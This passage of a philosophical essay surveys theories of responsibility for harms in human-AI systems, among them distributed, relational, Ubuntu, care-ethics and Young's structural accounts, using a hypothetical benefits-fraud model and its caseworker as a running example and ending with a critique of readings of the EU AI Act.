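Two Dutch cases show how the default assignment of responsibility can change. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held each of three cyclists riding abreast entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. A similar rule allowed three boats to moor side by side on a river. When a fourth joined them in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three could not easily move.

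The caseworker can reject a single flag about as easily as the cyclist can drop back, but he cannot change the threshold, just as the first three boats could not leave. On this reading, he is responsible for the one decision but not for the pattern across thousands of claims. That seems right, but it brings back the control condition, which individualists also use. The more Floridi adjusts responsibility to what people could have done, the closer he comes to their view, though he still does not require anyone to be at fault.

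Floridi accepts that responsibility without fault can seem unfair. He says some cases really are unfair, because people find themselves responsible for something they could not have prevented. In other cases, he thinks advance notice partly makes up for it. But notice helps only people who can act on it, and he concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign in protest more easily than a young employee can.

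Floridi also worries that the rule would make people too cautious. A caseworker who is fully responsible for every wrongful stoppage could protect himself by rejecting every flag, and real fraud would go unpunished. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks. For instance, the ministry could also count missed fraud as a bad outcome.

### Neither an individual nor a group

Some networks of people and AI may be too complex for existing theories of responsibility. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues discuss such combinations in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, where behaviour emerges from interactions between the parts and nobody could predict it by studying each part alone. Someone who uses a chatbot to help write an abstract can still say which sentences are hers, but if a brain implant passed signals back and forth between her and a language model, it would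 be much harder to say which ideas were hers.

If such a system causes a catastrophe, it may be unfair to single out individuals as responsible. But Lyreskog and colleagues think the usual accounts of collective responsibility fail too, because they require all members to know they belong to the group, identify with it, intend the outcome as a group, and contribute to that outcome. Someone whose records help train the fraud model may not know it exists, and the model has no intentions.

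This objection works against theories that depend on shared intentions. It is much weaker against List's account of group agents, on which a ministry can act through its procedures even if many employees have never heard of the policy. So the ministry and the supplier could each still be responsible. The larger network that includes both of them, the model and the people in the data has no clear membership. For networks like this, Lyreskog and colleagues put most weight on forward-looking responsibility, which they describe in terms of what people owe to one another.

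### The humans who can stop the work

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, agrees with Hanson that people and machines act together but, unlike Hanson, concludes that the people are responsible. He accepts that a self-driving car has a limited kind of agency, because it pursues a destination, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But people choose the destination, supervise the car and can take over or stop it, and the car cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The adult is responsible even though the child holds the gun and does most of the work.

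It remains to be decided which humans are in charge. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. After one of its test cars hit a bus, Google accepted "some responsibility". After a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks responsibility points to the driver if the driver supervises the car, and to the engineers if they monitor and update it. Where both are true, he leaves the matter open and offers questions to ask:

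- Who supervises the system, and who can start or stop it?
- Whose preferences does it follow?
- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves?
- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

In the benefits case, the answer varies by question. The ministry can switch the model off, but the caseworker cannot. The model applies the ministry's threshold. The manager is best placed to see the pattern of errors, and the supplier knows most about how the model works. None of the answers is "the combination", and most are someone other than the caseworker.

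Writing about healthcare, Kropp and Renner stress in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* that people and robots depend on each other. A robot cannot act without people to deploy and maintain it, and they cannot do that work without the robot and its infrastructure. Nyholm can accept this, because depending on a machine is different from taking orders from it. A hospital may be unable to operate without its robot, but its managers still decide whether to keep using it.

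His account is weaker on supervision. In his version of the Tesla case, he stipulates that the driver would take over if necessary, but whether drivers can do this is part of the dispute. He also accepts that a real responsibility gap could open if people lost control of an advanced machine and could not switch it off. His argument covers systems that someone can still control, at least indirectly, and it supports a duty not to build systems that no one can control.

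### Reasons, blame and payment

A unit made up of a caseworker and a model cannot explain its decision to the claimant, feel guilty about it or repay her. The caseworker can explain it and feel guilty, and the ministry can repay her, but each is then answering for the decision separately.

Hanson replies that the impossibility of punishing a computer does not show that it had no share in the responsibility, because a court decides whether someone is guilty before it decides on a sentence. People also reward and punish toddlers and dogs without thinking them morally responsible. The point about punishment is fair, but people often ask for reasons in order to find out who is responsible, not only after that has been settled.

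Treating people and machines as one unit could also give people an excuse. Keles (2025), in *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, argues that virtues and vices can belong to a human-AI system as a whole, but also describes an official who wrongly denies someone benefits and then blames the algorithm. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) asks whether extended entities might be responsible in addition to individuals or in place of them. Only the second option excuses the official. Brey (2014) avoids the problem by giving technological artefacts important moral roles without making them moral agents. An inquiry could then describe exactly how the algorithm influenced the official and still hold only people and organisations responsible.

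Floridi would say that this attention to blame is misplaced, because his aim is to prevent harm. That answers the complaint that a network cannot feel guilty, but prevention also depends on people. A rule announced by the ministry changes the fraud model only if engineers retrain it, and they do so when somebody with authority asks them to or when they expect trouble if they don't.

It is uncertain whether the rule would prevent much harm. Floridi expects that the more people are responsible for a harm, the more likely one of them is to call for caution. But each might instead wait for someone else to speak, and he gives no evidence that this is less likely. A ministry could test the rule by introducing it in some offices and comparing their errors with those of other offices.

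Even if the rule worked, it would come too late for the claimant who has already lost her income. But Floridi's account offers her something that Hanson's does not, because he insists that the responsibility belongs to the agents (it is "theirs") and not to the network. She could ask the engineers, the official, the manager and the caseworker for an explanation, and none of them could refuse on the grounds that the system had decided.

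## Relational accounts of autonomy and responsibility

Floridi thinks the caseworker must answer for the stopped payments because he helped cause the harm. Philosophers who take a relational view add that he owes this answer to the claimant in particular, because his decision affected her. They also point out that his ability to decide well depends partly on other people, including the manager who gave him six minutes.

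The word "relational" covers three claims, and a philosopher can accept any one of them without the others. One is that people can be autonomous only in suitable social conditions. Another is that anyone responsible *for* something is also responsible *to* someone. The most ambitious is that people's relations with others make them who they are.

None of these accounts makes responsibility collective. When a doctor owes her patient an explanation, one person owes it to another. *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* points out that the relational theories of analytic philosophers still refer to individual actors, even when many people contributed to an algorithm. Iris Marion Young's social connection model goes well beyond that by making everyone who takes part in an unjust process share responsibility for changing it.

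### Fear of overriding the machine

Suppose the caseworker suspects that a flag is wrong. He has the authority to reject it, but a colleague who rejected many flags recently lost her job, so he confirms it. Nobody has deceived or physically forced him. If autonomy is the self-sufficient exercise of the will, then he acted autonomously, though without much courage.

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar challenged that picture of autonomy in *Relational Autonomy*, a collection they edited in 2000. In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) describes Mackenzie and Stoljar's view of autonomy as the capacity to live by values and projects that other people recognise and support. Causal and constitutive theories of relational autonomy differ over the role of this support.

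Causal accounts of relational autonomy hold that autonomy consists of abilities inside the person, which social relations produce or damage. A child learns to trust her own judgement because adults take it seriously, and an employee can lose that trust after years of being punished for using their own judgement. Constitutive accounts hold that social relations are part of what autonomy is. On this view, someone whose boss can punish him at will for a sincere judgement is not fully autonomous, however confident he feels.

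A second caseworker faces the same threat but is not easily intimidated, and she thinks as clearly as she would in a tolerant office. On a causal version she is autonomous, and her frightened colleague may not be. On a constitutive version neither is fully autonomous, because both work under the threat. The ministry could therefore satisfy a causal theorist by hiring people like her or training the others to trust themselves, but to satisfy a constitutive theorist it would have to remove the threat, for example by guaranteeing that nobody loses a job for rejecting flags in good faith. How often managers discourage overrides is an empirical question.

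The constitutive version implies, awkwardly, that if the thick-skinned caseworker rejects a doubtful flag and loses her job, she lacks autonomy just when she seems most independent. A constitutive theorist can reply that she governed her own choice but not her working life. That is reasonable, but it means that a lack of autonomy in this sense doesn't settle how much praise or blame she deserves. Nor does it settle how much her frightened colleague deserves, since he knew the flag was doubtful and could have rejected it. The threat makes his failure easier to forgive and gives the claimant a complaint against whoever threatened him.

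The claimant's own autonomy matters too. Tiribelli (2023) argues in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* that the principle of autonomy, as currently stated in AI ethics, misses many of the ways in which AI can violate autonomy, including harms tied to the legacy of colonisation. The AI Act's duty to tell claimants about the system respects their autonomy in a narrow sense, by giving them information. That information is of little use to a claimant who has nobody to help her appeal and whose landlord won't wait for the rent.

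### An explanation the claimant can demand

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) calls the person who acts the "agent" of responsibility and the person affected the "patient". He starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, and assumes without much argument that only humans can meet them. But he thinks standard accounts neglect the patient, who can rightly ask why the agent acted as they did.

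Coeckelbergh therefore has two reasons for wanting AI to be explainable. The familiar one concerns the agent. In one version of it, *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a human in the loop can be responsible for a decision only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), researchers on explainable AI also want to make it easier to attribute responsibility to the people who develop and deploy a system. The other reason is that the person affected by the decision has her own claim to an explanation.

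These reasons can require different things. Suppose the ministry gives caseworkers a screen showing which data raised each score, and a caseworker studies it carefully before confirming a flag. He knows what he is doing, but if the claimant then receives a letter saying only that her claim "did not meet the requirements", he and the ministry have still failed her. An individualist who was mainly looking for someone to blame might not notice this failure.

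Coeckelbergh does not think the person affected by the decision is entitled to a complete account of how the model works. People rarely give one another complete causal explanations. They select what the other person wants and needs to know. In this case, she may need to know that two payslips arrived in the same month, and how to correct the record. He recommends asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need, and allowing others to ask on behalf of those who can't. The technical output of an explainable system is useful only as far as it helps a human being answer the people asking.

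He also asks whether an explanation is the same as a reason, but leaves the question open. In the benefits case they clearly differ. "Your score was 83 and the threshold was 80" explains why the payments stopped, but it gives the claimant no reason to accept that she did anything wrong.

It can be hard to find a person who can answer. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things" to the problem of many hands, since a system has many interacting parts and the faulty one may not be the AI. It could be a sensor in an aircraft or, in the ministry, an old payroll link that reports payments under the wrong date and that nobody working on the model has ever looked at. Investigators then need records of what each part did and when.

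In high-frequency trading and some military systems, machines act so fast that "the 'Why?' always comes too late", and Coeckelbergh wants society to consider whether to allow that much automation. By contrast, nothing about the technology forces the ministry to stop someone's benefit payments before anyone has spoken to her.

### Exposure to the person harmed

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think something important would be missing if a caseworker wrote the claimant a good explanation but didn't care what happened to her. Matthias bases his responsibility gap on a lack of knowledge and control, but Vallor and Vierkant deny that this lack makes AI special, because people often don't know why they acted either. They cite experiments in which hunger, tiredness or images that people did not consciously notice seemed to influence decisions, though they admit that researchers dispute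 how reliable such findings are. But people sometimes make mistakes they can't explain, and others hold them responsible anyway.

Vallor and Vierkant justify holding people responsible by its effects on their future behavior. They see being responsible as less like being lactose intolerant, a stable trait, than like being a competent mountain biker, a skill that takes constant practice. People maintain this skill partly through the reactions of others, as when a victim's indignation makes someone ashamed and more careful next time. This works only if the person who acted is vulnerable to the person harmed, so that the victim's reaction can change him. Machines are not vulnerable in this way, and the people behind them often aren't either. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

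Their main example is a diagnostic error that leaves a patient permanently disabled. If a doctor made the error face to face, she might be unable to say, even in hindsight, why she missed the right diagnosis, but both she and the patient would know that she must answer for it. If the patient had instead uploaded his test results to an autonomous system that made the same error, it would be less clear who must answer. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output as part of a team of engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear whether any of them owes him an answer. But if that professional had invented the system, built it and been the only person to deploy it, she would clearly have to answer for the error, although she might understand it no better. This is a good argument that the system's opacity is not the whole problem, because the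 opacity stays the same while the number of people changes.

Vallor and Vierkant also describe an airline desk agent who deals with stranded passengers. Ten years ago she could phone the operations staff and plead on the passengers' behalf. Now automated systems rebook them, and she can do little except point them to an app. The passengers can make her miserable, but they know it is unfair to blame her, and their anger doesn't improve anything. Vallor and Vierkant count this as an injury to her as well, because her job prevents her from acting responsibly when the situation calls for it.

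The caseworker has more power than the desk agent because he can reject a flag, but he is less exposed because he never meets the claimant. He is vulnerable instead to his manager, who will notice if he gets through 60 files instead of 80 but may never hear about a wrong decision. To narrow the gap, the ministry would have to make the people with power more exposed to those their decisions affect. For instance, the official who sets the threshold could spend a day each month hearing appeals from people whose payments had stopped.

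However, exposure can backfire because people who expect anger may hide their mistakes. This is one reason aviation has confidential reporting schemes. Vallor and Vierkant partly answer this objection by requiring that reactions be proportionate and that the injured person also listen. But they offer no evidence that meeting victims makes software teams more careful, and they leave the design of a solution to later work.

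Their idea of answering is broader than giving reasons. Suppose a man borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver hit it. He is not to blame, but he owes his friend an account of what happened and some help with the police report. Other people who have been harmed may care less about an account than about an apology, a remedy or a reform. On this view, even if the caseworker had confirmed the flag on excellent evidence, he might owe the claimant something, such as a phone call to get her payments restarted.

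### Persons through other persons

Some ethical traditions reject the individualist view of the person that the claims about autonomy and answerability leave in place. Ubuntu, a tradition of sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person is a person through other persons. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises the researcher Sabelo Mhlambi's argument that the harms done by automated decision systems are in essence violations of this relational personhood. According to a summary of his paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, he wants to replace rationality with relationality as the mark of a person. On this view, people continually grow into personhood, and can lose and regain it. Its measures are social progress, social harmony and human dignity, which depend on one another.

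The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has tried to formulate Ubuntu as a moral theory that deserves consideration alongside utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. According to a summary of one of his talks in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, his version holds that people should pursue harmonious relationships. The theory often leads to the same conclusions as its Western rivals, but for different reasons. For example, under Metz's theory, a man who can save either his mother or a stranger should save his mother because of their long communal tie.

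In the benefits case, an individualist asks whether the flag was correct and, if it wasn't, who was at fault. Someone applying Ubuntu would also ask, even if the flag was correct, how the process affects the relationship between the claimant and the community that supports her. On this view, the ministry would hear her before it stopped her money, and if she had cheated, it would look for a way for her to repay and return to good standing. An individualist might also favour a hearing because it catches errors, but would have less reason to want one if the model rarely made any. Hearings take time, and the Berkman Klein Center quotes Mhlambi as saying that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". He accepts this, but the ministry evidently does not, since it has a target of 80 cases a day.

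But the example of the mother also points to a danger of favouritism. A caseworker who gave his cousin's file an extra half hour would be honouring a long-standing communal tie, and he would also be corrupt. The natural reply is that his post puts him in a relationship with every claimant, and he has to honour all of these relationships equally.

Confucian ethics can make that reply well because it understands people largely through their roles. In the *Analects*, Confucius describes good government as one in which the ruler is a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. By that standard, an office should call someone a reviewer only if it lets him review. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who has applied Confucian ideas to technology, argues that rituals, including everyday forms of courtesy and procedure, can help people keep moral skills they might otherwise lose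 to machines. For example, a ministry could have caseworkers read the claimant's statement before they see her score, and sign the letter with their own names. An individualist sees a signature mainly as a record of whom to blame, but a Confucian might value it because signing keeps the caseworker in the habit of treating the decision as his.

Feminist philosophers developed care ethics, which starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people for part of their life. Parks applies it through four phases from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and letting the recipient respond. The ministry's process fails at the first phase. The model detects irregular earnings, but nobody notices that the claimant's rent is due on Friday or that her elderly father depends on her income. Someone using the four phases would want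 a named person to deal with these needs, even while the fraud question was open, and a quick way for the claimant to say that the decision had gone wrong.

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane puts more weight on power and history. *Against Relationality*, a critique of her position, quotes a 2021 paper in which she argues that Western rationalism gives harmful systems a "veneer of objectivity". Her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), grounds ideas such as justice, bias and fairness in context and history. If investigators had concentrated on poor districts in the past, the ministry's records would show more fraud there, and a model trained on them would flag more people there. A caseworker could not see this in a single file, however long he had to read it, but the people who live in those districts might see it easily. Birhane would therefore start from their experience, whereas an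 individualist would usually start from a decision that somebody has complained about.

### A crash and two robots

Parks tests care ethics on an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. American investigators found that the software had detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact but reclassified her several times. It was designed to suppress emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying enough attention. Parks concludes that nobody noticed a vulnerable person, although the sensors detected an object. He also says that no Uber executive could apologise in person, but an executive could have done so. The more serious problem was that it was unclear who had the duty to apologise.

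His proposed remedies include records that allow a human to explain a crash, and asking passengers in advance whether the car should protect its occupants or minimise harm overall. The records would help the injured and the bereaved. Letting passengers choose is harder to defend on his own principles. He objects that a passenger never agreed to die for strangers, but people outside the car haven't agreed to die for the passenger either. He notes elsewhere that pedestrians and cyclists often bear the risks of automated cars, so a process based on care would have to consult them too.

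The comparison of social robots works better. QT is a child-sized robot used in therapy for autistic children. The therapist writes the scenarios, stays in the room, adjusts the robot when a child fidgets or looks away, and ends each session by having the child practice with a person. In trials, researchers have reported more eye contact and turn-taking with therapists after several sessions. Commercial companion robots for adults use similar technology, but their makers sell them as friends who are always available and routinely disclaim liability, and nobody has the job of noticing if an owner becomes lonelier.

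Parks tells the good cases from the bad by imagining the machine taken away. The machine was supporting people if they could still care for one another without it, though more slowly or less precisely, and was starting to replace them if they couldn't. The ministry might fail this test after a few years if it had hired caseworkers who had never assessed a claim without a score.

His evidence that companion robots do harm is weak. He cites studies that found short-term improvements in mood, and a small pilot study suggesting that older people may become lonelier after losing the robot. The robot could have displaced human company, or it could have been good company itself. Which is right may depend on what counts as company. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what happens to relational personhood when chatbots that console people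 simulate human social life without sharing in it. If the ministry gave the claimant a sympathetic chatbot to complain to, she might feel better, but nobody at the ministry would know that she had complained.

### Harmony at someone's expense

Relations can oppress people as well as support them. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Virginia Dignum suggests that a rule proposed for clinical ethics could also apply to AI. Under this rule, breaching an ethical principle is justifiable if the breach will probably enhance communal relationships more than following the principle would. The rule might seem to permit the ministry to treat benefit claimants harshly if most people in a town resented them and would feel more united as a result. The idea that people can lose their personhood is also alarming when applied to somebody accused of fraud.

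Defenders of Ubuntu can reply that people who unite against a neighbour are not in harmony with her, and that Mhlambi counts human dignity alongside harmony. Confucian texts also expect a good minister to object when a ruler is in the wrong, so loyalty to his manager would not excuse the caseworker's silence. Other writers want to change the Ubuntu tradition itself. Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), discussed in Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu that can keep women marginalised. They point out that the mines and electronic waste sites behind AI often displace or harm women who farm and care for others.

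These replies all limit what a community may do to its members. Individualists will say that this limit is just individual rights under another name. But relational theorists can draw a limit from the constitutive version of their own view, which counts domination itself as a loss of autonomy. They can therefore condemn the town's treatment of claimants without giving up the relational view.

### Borrowed traditions

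Writers on AI ethics often use Ubuntu superficially. According to Afrika Techno Policy, a blog on AI, law and political economy, they usually set out a known problem such as bias, introduce Ubuntu as a counterweight to Western individualism, praise solidarity and care, and stop there. *Automating Ambiguity* criticizes a cruder kind of borrowing. The makers of an operating system released in 2004 took the centuries-old word "ubuntu" as its name, and a web search for the word brings up the operating system.

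A fair test of a relational account is whether any procedure would change if its author deleted the word "relational". According to Afrika Techno Policy, some work on data passes this test. The usual approach lets each person consent to the use of her own data, but one claimant's file can help train a model that flags others like her, so her consent alone cannot justify the result. Some authors propose treating data as a commons that people govern together. A ministry using such a model might then have to give claimants' representatives a say over which records train it, a requirement that individual consent does not impose.

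The same blog notes that feminist ethics and other relational frameworks also support this conclusion. This makes it harder to claim that only Ubuntu could have produced the argument for a data commons, though it doesn't weaken the argument itself. The blog also finds that Mensah and van Wynsberghe's work gives little detail on procedure, despite the force of their moral argument.

### Several people who owe an answer

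Relational accounts give little help with dividing blame. Parks concedes that care ethics "will not offer a single algorithmic rule". Coeckelbergh observes that calling responsibility "distributed" does not settle how to distribute it, and his own account doesn't settle this either. If the engineer, the manager and the caseworker all affected the claimant, they may all owe her an answer, but nothing in their relationship to her shows who deserves the most blame.

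Individualists do not have a formula either, since deciding whether the manager's ignorance was negligent takes judgement. But they at least know to look at what each person knew and could have done. Coeckelbergh insists that a relational approach should never become an excuse for evading responsibility. To prevent that, somebody has to turn a general duty to answer into a particular person's duty.

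Thompson proposes specifying who is responsible for which decisions before anything goes wrong. A ministry that stops a claimant's payments could also give the responsible official the power to reverse the decision, and print her name and telephone number on the letter. She would owe the claimant an answer even if an engineer made the mistake, and she could restart the payments while others looked for the cause. A disciplinary panel could not judge from her apology how much the engineer was to blame.

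## Shared responsibility for the conditions in which AI is used

The official whose name is on the letter can restart one claimant's payments, but she can't hire more caseworkers or stop voters from rewarding politicians who promise to be tough on benefit fraud. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that many people share responsibility for conditions like these, including people who have done nothing wrong. Young meant a forward-looking responsibility, which here is a duty to help change the conditions.

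### Liability and social connection

Young's 2006 article *Responsibility and Global Justice* explains the idea using the example of sweatshops. Suppose a factory owner locks the fire exits and workers die. Under what Young calls the liability model, a court looks for the people who caused the deaths knowingly and freely, and separates them from everyone else. This model works for the locked exits but works badly for low pay and long hours, because almost everyone involved has an excuse. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) lists the excuses Young discusses: people say they didn't know, they were working for someone else, or competition left them no choice, and poor countries say they could not otherwise survive on the world market. These excuses are often partly true, and punishing one owner leaves the next under the same pressure.

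Young calls it structural injustice when many people pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and the combined effect is unjust. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) takes an example from Young's later work, in which landlords, estate agents, tenants and buyers all behave in ordinary ways, and poorer people can't find anywhere to live.

Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who takes part in such a process shares a duty to change it. One shopper who stops buying shirts can't change the process alone, so people have to organise. They also have to question rules that everyone accepted as normal. Young meant the model to supplement liability, so the owner who locked the exits is still legally liable.

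The benefits case seems to need both models. The manager who set the caseworkers' target may be at fault, and the ministry might dismiss her. But a successor with the same budget and minister would probably bring the target back within a year.

### Who should do more

People share this duty unequally. Young gives four grounds for assigning someone a larger part of it: power over the process, privilege (benefiting from the process), interest in changing it, and collective ability, which means belonging to a group that can already act together. In the benefits case they might apply like this:

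| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Controls the model but not the target | Earns money from the contract | Weak, unless errors threaten the contract | Could work with other suppliers |
| Ministry | Sets the threshold and target, and can switch the model off | Saves on staff | Mixed, since it wants fewer errors and lower costs | Has staff, records and lawyers |
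| Caseworkers' union | Can bargain over workload | Little | Strong, since members may take the blame | Has members in every office |
| Claimants | Very little alone | None | Strongest of all | Weak until they organise |
| Voters | Tiny alone, large together | May pay lower taxes | Weak, unless they expect to need benefits | Have parties and elections |

The ministry bears the largest share of responsibility. The union bears some too, although it didn't choose the model and an investigator looking for someone to blame would have little reason to examine it. It could ask every caseworker how long a proper review takes, publish the answer and demand protection for members who reject flags, whereas a caseworker who tried this alone might lose his job.

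Young gives claimants some responsibility for an injustice that they suffer, since they know what the process does to people and have the strongest motive to change it. Buddeberg adds that they often depend on help from people who are better off. During Robodebt, people who had received debt notices told their stories through the volunteer campaign #NotMyDebt, and Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took test cases to court. Still, giving claimants any responsibility sounds harsh, and a woman who is about to lose her home has a good excuse for doing nothing except looking for money.

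The grounds also conflict. Claimants have the most interest and the least power, while voters who benefit from low taxes have little motive to use the power they have. Young doesn't say how to weigh the grounds against each other, so people can use her list to start an argument about who should do more, but not to settle it.

### A duty to notice

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel based shared responsibility on communication. He thought that anyone who argues seriously already treats other people as entitled to reasons, and so belongs with them to a "communication community". As Buddeberg explains, Apel held that all members of this community share responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them publicly and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. They can set up institutions to do the work, such as the European AI Office, which is Buddeberg's example.

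Suppose nobody at the ministry has the job of checking whether the flags fall mainly on people with irregular earnings. An individualist may find it hard to blame any employee for not doing a job that nobody had. On Apel's account, a clerk in the appeals office who notices the pattern should say so, and the people who hear her should make sure someone investigates. Similarly, each of the dozen suppliers who trained their models on the same faulty data could have had a duty to help set up a body to test the data, even if Collins is right that they had no duty as a group.

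Apel's conclusion is more convincing than his argument for it. A person may owe reasons to the people she argues with but have no duty to look for problems that affect strangers. Young's starting point, that people take part in the process that causes the harm, is easier to defend, and Buddeberg herself finds it less abstract.

### What Buddeberg adds to the human in the loop

Buddeberg builds on both philosophers. She welcomes laws on AI and the practice of putting a human in the loop, but she thinks this person can do the job only if they understand how the system reached its proposal, know the relevant moral and legal considerations and can give them due weight, and have enough time to review the proposal critically. Buddeberg considers it unclear in many cases whether such a person could be found. If nobody can follow how a system reached its result, the person in the loop cannot justify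 the result and can at most explain why people are using the system.

The caseworker fails the condition about time because he has only six minutes. He can't change that himself, and his manager may not be able to either if parliament has set the budget. So even someone who wants a single competent overseer has a reason to care about shared responsibility, because no one can be a competent overseer unless other people provide the conditions for it.

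Buddeberg extends this responsibility to cover the working conditions of the people who make AI systems possible. She relies on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of field research. According to the study, workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data often have very short contracts, extremely long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Buddeberg sees a close resemblance to Young's sweatshops, but considers this problem harder because few users know that the work exists and they can hardly avoid AI, whereas most shoppers in rich countries could buy fewer clothes. She therefore puts her hopes in cross-border trade unions, stricter laws, higher taxes on AI companies and public debate about which systems people should not want at all. In her view, these include machines that bear responsibility themselves,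 a possibility that List takes seriously.

Such a debate needs an attentive public, and Buddeberg admits that the companies increasingly control the platforms on which people would hold it. She also concedes that governments tend to scale back laws against injustice in supply chains when they worry about competitiveness. She replies that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be true, but someone with one free evening a week has good reason to spend it on efforts that might succeed. Her main text also overstates the existing law a little, because it counts the withdrawn AI Liability Directive among the laws that Europe has adopted. She corrects this only in a footnote.

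### Critics who want to move the individual aside

Buddeberg leaves individual liability in place. Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, thinks ethics should no longer start from the individual. His main example is companies' use of data that millions of people leave behind online to train models that predict how other people will behave. No single user makes these models possible, and a user who quits makes no difference. Mühlhoff concludes that users are responsible collectively, not individually. He includes people who refuse to use the services, because their refusal is often a response to what everyone else does.

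He rejects any division of this responsibility into individual shares. He criticises Floridi's "distributed responsibility" for treating the outcome as a sum of small contributions. The criticism is slightly unfair because Floridi holds each contributor fully responsible, though Floridi does begin by identifying who contributed.

Mühlhoff calls users a "series", a term Young took from Jean-Paul Sartre for people who behave alike without sharing an aim, such as passengers waiting for the same bus. Users become a real collective only when they take political responsibility together, above all by demanding strict regulation. Mühlhoff doesn't want governments to nudge people into better habits, because he thinks this moves the burden from the industry to consumers.

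His description of careless users doesn't fit the benefits claimants, who had to hand over their data to get any money. It fits the caseworkers better. Each one confirms flags alone, and their combined confirmations make the model look accurate. If they compared notes at a union meeting, they might find they all had doubts about the same kind of file.

In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, which concludes the book, Mühlhoff accuses ethics of "fetishising" the individual moral agent. But he also writes that ethics would be pointless without human beings who can listen, care and take responsibility. His position is therefore less radical than it sounds, because he still needs individuals but wants them to act as citizens instead of worrying about their private conduct. His claim that most Western ethics is about the individual agent needs more support. His chapter on collective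 responsibility does not examine particular theories, and List's account of group agents is an obvious exception.

### Does the AI Act assume an isolated individual?

Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that AI policy assumes a rational, self-sufficient individual who knows her rights and can enforce them. They include the EU's AI Act in this criticism, saying that it mainly considers harm to specific users or data subjects and has no framework for assessing communal, group-based or systemic risks.

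They offer little evidence from the Act's text. The only provision they cite by number is Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of certain groups, and they read it as an exception that confirms the Act is otherwise individualistic. They also point to exemptions for the police and migration authorities, but these show that lawmakers gave the state a lot of discretion, not that the Act is individualistic. They do not discuss Article 14, on human oversight, where one would expect to find the lone overseer if the Act assumed one.

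The claim that the Act has no such framework is too strong. *The ethics of regulation* (Loriga, 2026) quotes the first recital, which lists democracy, the rule of law and the environment among the things the Act should protect. Recital 31 covers the risk that social scoring can exclude whole groups, and recitals 110 and 111 cover systemic risks from general-purpose models. Recitals are part of the preamble and impose no duties themselves, but Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess which groups a high-risk system is likely to affect.

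A law can protect people as individuals without requiring any one individual to answer for a decision. Ericson and colleagues mostly offer evidence that the law protects individuals. The AI Act's oversight duties fall on organisations, so this evidence does not show that lawmakers want a single person to answer for the result.

They are more persuasive about data protection, because one person's consent does not protect the other people whom companies profile with her data. Even this argument is weaker in the benefits case, because a ministry usually processes claims under a statute and does not need consent. But their remark about access to justice applies directly, because a right to contest a decision is worth little to someone without the time, money or knowledge to use it.

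Ericson and colleagues want an openly anti-capitalist AI policy. Several of their proposals would also appeal to people who don't share that aim, including union bargaining over AI, community input into impact assessments, and powers to suspend a system or exclude a supplier from public contracts. The benefits case suggests that ownership is only part of the problem, because the caseworker would still have six minutes even if the ministry's own engineers had built the model.

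### Social contracts and moral exercises

Loriga treats the AI Act as a first social contract for AI, in the sense used by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In such a contract, people accept limits on their freedom if others do the same, and a common authority enforces the agreement. Loriga takes up a proposal by the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan to move from a human in the loop to a "society in the loop". One person's judgement may be enough for a system with narrow effects, but a system with broad effects should reflect the values of society as a whole.

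In one of Loriga's examples, a hospital uses AI to rank intensive-care patients by urgency, and staff can consult a card that describes the system's purpose and limits. A nurse notices that it keeps ranking elderly patients with certain symptoms too low. She overrides one ranking and files a report, which goes to both the supplier and an independent body. A similar system of reporting could help the benefits caseworker, who can now only reject flags one by one, because an outside body could compare reports from every office. Loriga also imagines random audits, after which a supplier would have six months to correct a fault before paying penalties tied to the system's revenue.

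The contract itself is harder to find. Loriga's best example of a public agreement is the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI, which involved over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders in 15 workshops. That is a serious consultation, but the people who didn't take part, who might well include benefit claimants, didn't agree to anything.

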